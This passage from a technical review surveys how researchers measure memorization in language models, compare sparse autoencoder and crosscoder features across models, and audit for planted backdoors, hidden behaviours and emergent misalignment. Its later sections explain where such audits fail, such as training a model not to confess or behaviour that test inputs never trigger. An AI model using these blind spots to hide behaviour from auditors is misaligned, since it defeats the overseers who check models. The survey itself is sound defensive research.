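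The need to train extra models also affects membership inference, which tries to determine whether an example was in a model's training data. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used 128 reference models per experiment and showed that strong attacks can succeed on pretrained language models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA, one of the strongest methods, was much less precise when developers had taken standard steps against overfitting, though its scores were still useful for ranking examples by risk.

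Training a pair of large twins takes less compute per text if the pair can be used to test many texts at once. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text plus book passages, biographies and test questions. The researchers randomly chose how many copies of each text to add, from 0 to 256. The texts with 0 copies show how well the second model predicts similar material it never saw.

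The comparison detected memorization that recitation tests missed. On Wikipedia passages, an 8-billion-parameter model gave measurably higher probabilities than its twin did to text it had seen four times, but exact recitation increased only at 16 copies or more. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies led to weaker memorization in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Texts added only during the first quarter of training were no longer memorized by the end.

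*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained on separate halves of a dataset. It scores each text by the average difference in log-probability per token between the model that saw the text and the one that didn't. One test shows that models can either derive or memorize the same kind of answer. The researchers trained models to give job applicants' portal numbers, which an unstated rule determined from six details in each application. When the rule was easy, models learned it and memorized almost no numbers, but when it was too hard, they memorized which number went with each applicant's name.

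Training on halves is a less exact control than removing one text. Suppose only three reports describe a rare disease. A random split has a one in four chance of putting all three in the same half. The model trained on the other half would then have seen nothing about the disease, and the score could count knowledge drawn from all three reports as memorization, although removing any one of them might make little difference.

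Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also use the comparison during training. They penalize a model whenever it gives a token a probability more than a set margin above the one given by the model trained on the other half of the data. In tests on student essays and medical cases, this reduced memorization of private details to near the level of an untrained model, with little loss of performance.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) avoids training a twin by using saved copies of the model from a single training run. It compares the model's improvement on a batch of texts after training on them with its improvement over the same period on texts it has not yet seen. For example, if the log-probability of a text rises from −130 to −70 while that of similar unseen texts rises from −130 to −125, the estimated effect of training on the text is 60 − 5 = 55. The method assumes that both groups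 would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither, and it requires the saved copies and a record of the data order.

Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut: they trained only the last layer of a network on each subset and reused the earlier layers of a network trained on all the data. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found only 38 CIFAR-100 pictures with a memorization value above 0.25, compared with 18,099. The earlier layers had already memorized the pictures, so the twins were indirectly exposed to pictures left out of their subsets. For image generators, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes estimating memorization from how sharply the training error curves around a picture.

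### Estimating the answer from one model

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, try to get the same answer without any retraining. They split a passage into a beginning $p$ and a continuation $s$, and count it as memorized by a model if

$$P(s\mid p)>m\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}>n.$$

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to recite the continuation. The second requires the continuation to be much more likely after its own beginning than after others. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", for example, that name may be likely after many other beginnings too. To estimate $P(s)$, the researchers average the continuation's probability after thousands of random beginnings from the training data.

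They first tested the metric on 25 target sequences. For each one, they made seven training sets of 1,000 documents, ranging from 180 loose variants of the target and no exact copies to 60 exact copies and no variants. They compared the resulting 175 models with models trained without the exact copies. As exact copies replaced variants, the prior-aware score and counterfactual memorization rose together. But they averaged the results over the 25 targets, leaving only seven data points. The test shows that both scores respond to exact copies, but not that the scores agree on individual passages.

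A second test compared the two scores on 50 individual Wikipedia passages, and their correlation was 0.71. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both scores start from the same number, the log-probability of the continuation after its own beginning. One score subtracts the twin's log-probability for the continuation, and the other subtracts its average log-probability after random beginnings. If all three quantities varied independently and by the same amount, the correlation would still be 0.5.

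Tiwari and colleagues then applied the metric to the OPT and Llama models. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that a recitation test would count as memorized failed the second condition. The highest percentages were for names of only four tokens, for which recitation is weak evidence of memorization. The threshold $n$ was the average ratio for stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". The second half of such a phrase is far more likely after the first half than after random text, so the threshold may be high enough to exclude some memorized passages.

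A more basic problem is that a continuation can be rare in general but still follow from its beginning by a rule. Suppose a model continues "seven, eight, nine" with the next three numbers 5% of the time, but produces them after random text only once in a billion attempts. The ratio is 50 million, so the metric would count the sequence as memorized, even though a twin would continue it just as well. The metric can recognize common phrases, but it cannot replace a twin for sequences that follow from arithmetic, counting or other rules.

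### Copies left in the twin's data

A twin is useful only if the information is missing from its training data. Suppose the private address from the first example also appears on another page with one digit changed. A twin trained without the first page might give the address a log-probability of −9 instead of −120. The difference would fall from 115 to 4, and the address would look almost as general as the counting sequence.

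Zhang and colleagues found this effect in real data. Among about 38,000 news documents with at least one near-copy, those with more near-copies tended to have lower counterfactual memorization (a correlation of −0.39). This happened because of their sampling method, in which each model trained on a quarter of the documents. A model trained without a given document still had a 25% chance of training on its near-copy if there was only one, and about a 90% chance of training on at least one if there were eight.

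They consider this a strength because the score filters out familiar phrases and public knowledge, but it is a weakness for an auditor looking for copyrighted text. If a model has memorized a novel from hundreds of copies, removing any one of them would hardly change its predictions. To detect the memorization, the auditor would need a twin trained without any copies or quotations of the novel.

Finding all the copies is difficult. As described earlier, Liu and colleagues deleted exact copies of memorized passages, and retrained models still completed about 40% of them. When they deleted all text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models still completed about 1%. But this filter also deletes unrelated text that contains the same short phrase, so the twin's training data differs from the original model's by more than the passage under study.

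Wei and colleagues had an easier task because they chose the texts themselves. They removed 7,540 web documents that matched the texts they planned to add, and dropped short texts that matched too many documents. An auditor of an existing model cannot choose texts that are easy to separate from the rest of the data.

### When the reference model saw the text too

Auditors often have no twin and must use another public model as the reference. If both models have memorized a text, the difference between them can disappear. For example, both encoders had trained on the same 40,000 pictures, and the average score for those pictures was −0.001. The score could not detect anything that both encoders had memorized about them.

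The error grows with how well the reference model remembers the text. In the address example, using a reference that never saw the address gave an estimate of about 166 bits of unintended memorization. If the reference had seen the address and gave it a log-probability of −25, the estimate would fall to 29 bits, and at −5 it would be zero.

The experiments of Morris and colleagues on real text have this weakness, but the error may have been small. The researchers removed duplicates, and *Hubble* suggests that the reference models' larger training data should leave a weaker trace of each text. The error would be much larger for quotations that models from several companies can recite.

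A small difference from a public model is therefore not evidence that a text is general knowledge. A large difference is better evidence of memorization, but it can also arise because one model is more capable or knows more about the subject. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that the choice of reference model determines what counts as memorization. For example, a medical model's ordinary knowledge of medicine could count as memorized if the reference is a general language model. Crosscoders, which look for features that only one of two models has, also depend on this choice.

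One option is a reference model released before the text was written, which cannot have seen it. An older model is usually weaker, so the auditor should also compare the two models on similar texts too recent for either to have seen. If the newer model's log-probability is higher by 30 on the suspect text and by 25 on the similar texts, only the remaining 5 would suggest memorization. The auditor would need to check that this difference exceeds the normal variation between texts.

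## Dictionary features that change with the random seed

A twin helps an auditor only if the auditor already knows which text to test. To search for memorized content or unusual behaviour without choosing texts in advance, researchers can split each model's activations into features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to recognizable properties, and look for features that only one model has. However, the tool that finds the features starts from random weights, so it can find different features each time, even in the same model.

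### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to describe one layer's activations using a dictionary of features instead of neurons. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, and the SAE rebuilds each list of activations from only a few of them.

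Let $h$ be the layer's activations for one token. A common type, the TopK SAE, computes

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$, gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$, holds one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's score and adds up the results to get $\hat h$. Training the SAE adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the constants $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ to bring $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible.

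Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). If the encoder uses the same directions and the constants are zero, the scores are 3, 5 and 4. With $k=1$, only the second feature stays active, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly, so one feature describes the activations of both neurons. Researchers then name the feature after what the texts that activate it have in common, often with a language model's help.

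### Different features from the same model

The order of features in a dictionary is as arbitrary as the order of neurons in a layer, so researchers match features by the cosine similarity of their directions. A common rule counts two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which is far above chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, and none of its features then reached 0.7 with any feature in the other.

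Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They matched the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

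Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Because both were trained on the same language model, the differences between them could not reflect anything that one model had learned and another had not. Treating unshared features as memorized or idiosyncratic would therefore have misclassified about 92,000 features in each SAE.

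In a dictionary of about 33,000 features for the smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new dictionary, only about 1% would lack a counterpart. Some features are therefore much more reproducible than others.

Some unmatched features were meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary activated on short groups of characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. The second SAE had missed a recognizable pattern in the activations.

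### What stable and unstable features respond to

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured how reproducible each feature is. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and different starting weights. For each feature in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

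The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. If an auditor trained one such SAE on each of two identical copies of GPT-2, about 4,100 features in the first dictionary would seem to be missing from the second model. A few real differences would be hard to find among that many false ones.

The stable features carried most of the useful information. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effect of removing stable features from the SAE's reconstruction with that of removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because these activate less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Removing the unstable features made the reconstruction only slightly worse and had a modest effect on GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Removing the stable features did much more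 damage.

Unstable features often responded to the spelling of words. A language model described some of them as responding to words that start with "Div" or "Tro". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of its explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of its explanations of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. Stable features were more likely to respond to a word's role or meaning, for example to reflexive pronouns or to expressions of purpose like "so as to".

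A convincing explanation is not evidence that a feature is reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but explanations of the features could score well in automatic tests.

### The same space divided differently

Features can fail to match even when two dictionaries describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets consist of three perpendicular directions and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

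Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens in practice. The unstable features in each dictionary were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The main directions spanned by the unstable features in one dictionary also accounted well for the unstable features in the others, so the same subspace recurred with different individual features.

They reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that features can be unstable because they share a subspace, but not that every unstable feature in a language model has this cause.

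### How much depends on the training method

More training makes features more reproducible, up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens from the language model Gemma-2-2B. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well before it has trained long enough for its features to be reproducible.

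The share of unstable features also depends on the type of SAE. Some SAEs penalize the total of the scores instead of fixing the number of active features. On GPT-2, only 0.3% of the features in one such SAE were unstable, but it accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs. Among features still in use, the share that recurred across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, in one setting the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features in use, so the number of shared features rose less steeply, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

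In *Position* (2025), Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue that high consistency is achievable and report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This score is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because it is the average similarity of matched features, while the 42% is the share above a threshold. If half of all pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

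### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can point in the same direction but activate on different inputs. In November 2026, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what features do. The test used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs in each of three settings. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in its output, $\delta$. Li then did the same with the matched feature from another seed's dictionary, which gave a change $\delta'$. The error, summed over the test images, was

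$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which is the error when the second removal changes the output in the same direction but only half as much. Li tested 640 features in each setting, pairing each with its match in the four other dictionaries.

| Model and layer | Average active features per image patch | Matched pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other dictionaries |
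|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 76 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions, so the passes were not due to chance. But a close match in direction did not guarantee a pass. In the first setting, 512 pairs had encoder and decoder similarities that were both above 0.7, and 208 of them failed.

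The pass rate was lowest where the SAEs used the most features at once, so it may depend as much on the SAEs as on the image models. The cause is uncertain because the settings also differed in other ways. Li did not test language models.

Li also tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted combination of all the features in the second dictionary. This raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 304 to 345 out of 2,560 in the first setting and by similar amounts in the others. Most failures therefore can't be explained by the second SAE splitting one feature into several narrower ones. The result is still compatible with shared subspaces, because strengthening or weakening whole features cannot turn one set of axes into another.

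### Rare features and memorized content

Features that activate rarely tend to be less reproducible. In Song and colleagues' experiment, features that activated fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matches, compared with 0.96 for those that activated more than 26,700 times.

Song and colleagues suggest that this happens because a dictionary has room for only some of the patterns in the data. In their artificial data, the number of features an SAE used for a group of patterns grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group twice as common as another got about 2.6 times as many features. This leaves very few features for the rarest patterns, and different runs may learn different rare patterns.

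Frequency only partly explains which features recur. Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched features activated more often than features present in all nine dictionaries. Given one stable and one unstable feature from Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues could identify the stable one 61% of the time from frequency alone, compared with 50% by guessing. They could identify it 82% of the time from each feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary, with isolated features less likely to recur. But this test excluded features that activated fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens (about 76 times per million), so it does not cover the rarest features.

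One might expect to find memorized content in those features. If a model has memorized a private address from one page, a feature for that address would activate on almost nothing else. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* offers some support for this. It reports that very small networks that overfitted a small dataset stored individual data points instead of general features.

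Features for memorized content may therefore be among the least reproducible, but none of these studies tested whether features that respond to memorized passages recur less often than other equally rare features. The *Hubble* models would suit such a test because their developers know which passages they added and how many copies of each. Passages that a model has seen thousands of times could be an exception, since they may be common enough for every SAE to learn the same features for them.

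If the conjecture is right, a feature that appears in only one dictionary could reflect memorized content or just the SAE's random start. The absence of such a feature would not rule out memorization either, because the SAE may have missed content the model memorized.

Comparing two separately trained language models adds another difficulty. According to *Features of SAEs are universal*, models trained with different seeds can represent the same things in spaces that differ by a seemingly random rotation, so an SAE trained on one model fails on the other. Crosscoders learn a single dictionary for both models, which avoids having to match separate ones, but they also start from random weights.

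An auditor can reduce false differences by training several SAEs on each model and keeping only the features that recur within that model. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from such features, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. However, this filter would tend to remove rare features first. If memorized content is concentrated in rare features, the auditor would discard some of the evidence of it.

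## Searching for behaviour that only one model has

An auditor can use a crosscoder's joint dictionary to look for features that only one of two models has. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. They hope it will reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, such as a political bias or a hidden response to a particular phrase.

### One dictionary for two models

Both models process the same text. For each token, let $a$ be the activations of model A and $b$ those of model B. The crosscoder combines them to score each feature, then rebuilds each model's activations separately:

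$$z=\text{BatchTopK}\big(\tfrac12(W_{\text{enc}}^{A}a+W_{\text{enc}}^{B}b)\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}^{A}z,\qquad \hat b=W_{\text{dec}}^{B}z.$$

BatchTopK resembles the TopK step in a sparse autoencoder, but it keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. Each feature $i$ has one activation but two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. If the feature helps to rebuild only model A's activations, its direction for model B should be short. Researchers therefore compare the lengths:

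$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

With lengths of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is 0.9. A value near 1 suggests that only model A has the feature, and a value near 0.5 suggests that both do.

### Shared features that look exclusive

This ratio can be misleading. Early crosscoders kept the number of active features low with an L1 penalty, which multiplies each feature's activation by the combined length of its two directions. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways this penalty makes shared features look exclusive to one model.

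The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in a chat model and 0.2 in its base model. If the feature's activation is 1, training sets the length $d$ of each model's direction to minimize the squared error plus the penalty, for example $(s-d)^2+0.5d$, where $s$ is the feature's strength in that model. The best length is $s-0.25$, or zero if that is negative. The chat model's direction gets a length of 0.75 and the base model's gets zero, so the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

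The second is that the crosscoder can split a shared feature in two. One feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two features, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model, also add 2 in total if they activate as strongly as the shared feature. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared feature over the two separate ones.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of a feature's chat-model contribution that best fits the base model's activations, and divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. In the shrinkage example, the result is 0.2, so the base model has the feature at a fifth of the chat model's strength. They also run the test separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt, which reveals split features, and on the part it missed, which reveals shrunken ones.

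In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most failed these checks. Most of the apparently exclusive features from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK has no penalty that shortens directions, and it discourages splitting a shared feature because the split uses up two of the limited number of active features.

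The correction also made the ranking of features more useful. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how closely its predictions matched the chat model's own. The half of the BatchTopK features ranked more exclusive closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured in each response, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the more exclusive half did no better than the other.

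A BatchTopK crosscoder can still miss much of the difference between two models. Over full responses, adding all its features closed 59% of the gap between the models, but adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that now activates on different inputs.

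### Reserving features for each model

Crosscoders also tend to overlook real differences, because training favours shared features, which reduce the error for both models instead of one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore divided the dictionary's 131,072 features in advance, reserving 5% for each model and leaving 90% shared. A feature reserved for model A can't help rebuild model B's activations, so training doesn't push it to be useful for both.

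They first tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. They randomly transformed the second model's concept directions to imitate a difference in architecture. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two other crosscoders, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. But it usually also produced more false positives, either by marking shared concepts as exclusive or by learning features that matched no concept.

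Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched stretches of text instead of individual tokens. For example, when "1989" was a single token in one model but was split into "198" and "9" in the other, they paired the activations at the end of the number. Each comparison used 100 million such pairs from web pages and chats.

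They tested what a feature does by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. A negative multiple weakens the feature. The table shows the main results.

| Feature | Found in | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen and the DeepSeek model | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |
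| American exceptionalism | Llama | Claims of American superiority | No clear effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Refusal of harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | Attempts to reproduce protected text |

Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Weakening the first feature led to a more truthful answer. Weakening the copyright feature stopped GPT-OSS from refusing, but the model usually invented the requested text instead of reciting it. The feature therefore controls whether the model refuses and does not contain the copyrighted works.

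For the Llama–Qwen pair, the researchers had Claude 4.1 Opus rate answers to 30 prompts at each steering strength. Steering the party-alignment and American-exceptionalism features had a strong effect on the model where each was found and almost no effect on the other. The party-alignment feature appeared in all three crosscoders trained with different seeds, but the American-exceptionalism feature appeared in only two, so the features a crosscoder finds can depend on the seed, as they do with ordinary dictionaries. The party-alignment feature also appeared in the DeepSeek model, but this is not independent confirmation because that model was built on Qwen3.

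These features are evidence against treating unshared content as memorized. GPT-OSS applies its policy of refusing to reproduce song lyrics to many requests, and removing one training example would probably change it very little. The policy most likely comes from a choice its developers made in training, although Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. A feature can also be exclusive to one model even when the other model has the concept. Llama can describe the Chinese government's positions, but it has no matching direction that makes it adopt them.

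### Why most flagged features are false alarms

Most features in the reserved parts did not correspond to a meaningful difference between the models. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, 9,262 of the 13,106 reserved features were active and had understandable explanations. Claude flagged 602 of these as potentially important, and Jiralerspong and Bricken highlighted five with clear effects on behaviour.

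Many of the flagged features concerned hacking, violence or sexual content, and similar features appeared in both models' reserved parts. The two models also refused related requests in similar ways. The design may encourage such duplicates because it reserves the same number of features for each model, regardless of how many real differences there are.

A further test of exclusivity did not remove the problem. The researchers trained a linear map to translate directions from one model to the other, steered both models, and gave a feature the top score of 5 if the effects were completely different. But a random sample of features with this score included features for hiking trail descriptions, leap-year calculations and the web framework Django, none of which is an obvious difference between the models. When the researchers steered Qwen with a translated Llama feature for floating islands,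 it repeated phrases such as "the user is the user". A poor translation could explain that result as well as a real difference between the models.

Even an accurate flag produces mostly false alarms when important features are rare. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 features matter. A flag catches 80% of those and wrongly marks 10% of the rest, so it marks 16 important features and 98 unimportant ones. Only 16 of the 114 flagged features, or 14%, matter. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of features matter, the flag catches a fraction $h$ of them and its false-alarm rate is $f$, the fraction of flagged features that matter is

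$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If a second check had the same rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 13 of the 23 features left after both checks would be important, or 57%. But the two checks together would miss about 7 of the original 20 important features. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend their crosscoder as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests.

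### Tests with planted behaviour

Researchers can directly measure how often a search misses a behaviour by training the behaviour into models and then looking for it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten such models. Some had learned false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. One gave hints about a secret word, and another had come to prefer cats through training on number sequences. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects.

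Ordinary crosscoders often miss such behaviour because narrow training changes the activations only slightly. If the change is 1% of the size of the activations, ignoring it adds only 0.01% to the squared error. Kassem and colleagues therefore added a separate error for the difference $\Delta=b-a$ between the fine-tuned and original models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\big\lVert \Delta-(W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}})z_\Delta\big\rVert^2.$$

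Here $z_\Delta$ contains only the features that the crosscoder does not reserve for shared content, so shared features cannot account for the difference. The training data also included each model's responses to general prompts, which make the effects of fine-tuning easier to see.

The new crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models. An older design with designated shared features succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for the same setting). The researchers knew what they had planted, which made a relevant feature easier to recognize. By default, they also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training, though leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

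The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but this figure measures misses, because it counts the models in which the method found nothing useful. Of the three most exclusive features examined in each fine-tuned model, usually only the top one affected the planted behaviour. An auditor who trusted all three would often have followed two false leads for each real one.

They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the relative lengths fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed their tests. This is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A comparison with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would show whether the method can distinguish planted behaviour from ordinary changes.

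Comparing outputs can also reveal behaviour that only one model has. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model describe and group the differences. They compared this with a method that runs the answers through another model's sparse autoencoder. Both methods found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. On 500 new prompts, this description applied to only 17 answer pairs (3.4%), but it identified the right model in all 17.

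Methods that find planted behaviour may not find behaviour that arises in other ways. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and found that the success of audits depended greatly on how they had planted the behaviour. Behaviour learned from synthetic documents was easier to find than behaviour learned from demonstrations, and training the models more thoroughly not to confess also made audits harder.

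### Finding backdoors with clean models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input triggers. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) imagine a regulator that pays a company to train an image classifier and then checks whether the company added a backdoor. The regulator knows the training data and method, so it can train clean models with different seeds and measure how much they normally differ.

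The researchers trained 14 clean classifiers and 14 with backdoors. To create a backdoor, they added unrelated pictures to one class, such as flowers labelled "ship". Each model's score was its median distance from the clean models:

$$s(\theta)=\operatorname{median}_i\, d(\theta,\theta_i).$$

They tested each model with a threshold set using the other 27. They scored detection as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. With ordinary test pictures and the standard image network, the score ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 across two datasets and three training methods. With 14 models in each group, 0.86 means two errors in total, whether misses or false alarms, so the hit rate was at least 86% and the false-alarm rate at most 14%.

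Comparing a suspect model with several clean ones reduces the risk of mistaking ordinary variation for a backdoor, but only if the clean models cover the full range of that variation. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changes a suspect model's weights with how it changes those of clean models. The original method detected every backdoored model but also flagged two of six clean ones, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size eliminated both false positives, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

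Models can also be compared while people are using one of them. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small, clean draft model to propose the next few tokens, which the larger model accepts or rejects. When a trigger activates a backdoor, the larger model moves towards the attacker's response and accepts fewer proposals. Across four backdoors, a threshold that caught 95% of triggered queries also flagged between 3.3% and 9.7% of normal ones. If one query in 1,000 contained a trigger, only about 1% to 3% of the alarms would be real.

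### Behaviour that both models share

Model diffing cannot find harmful behaviour that both models have to the same degree. Two models can share such behaviour even when developers fine-tune them on different material. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which independently fine-tuned models had similar directions associated with misalignment, and changing the activations along those directions affected behaviour.

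The similarity may come from the original model, before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful training relied on the same small set of directions in the activations, which the original model already had. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identifies weights involved in misalignment from one harmful subject. Removing them before fine-tuning often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another subject.

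An auditor who compares a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice may find that the first talks more about medicine and the second more about money, but mistake the misalignment they share for common knowledge. Wrong answers that language models share can be mistaken for common knowledge in the same way.

Comparing each model with the original would work better, but the original may contain the relevant direction too. Kassem and colleagues found that strengthening their misalignment feature made the original model misbehave as well. Fine-tuning changed how readily the model used a direction it already had. A counterfactual twin, trained without the harmful material, would help show whether that material caused the change, but would not reveal a harmful tendency the twin had also learned from other data.

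### Behaviour that the auditor's inputs do not trigger

The comparison will miss a behaviour that only one model has if none of the inputs bring it out. Kempf and colleagues tested a version of Gemma trained to assume that its user was female. Both of their methods found that it gave shorter and less detailed answers than the original, but neither found the assumption. The researchers checked the answers they had collected and found that the model had never expressed it. Few of the prompts were suited to bringing it out, and even on such prompts the behaviour was rare and inconsistent.

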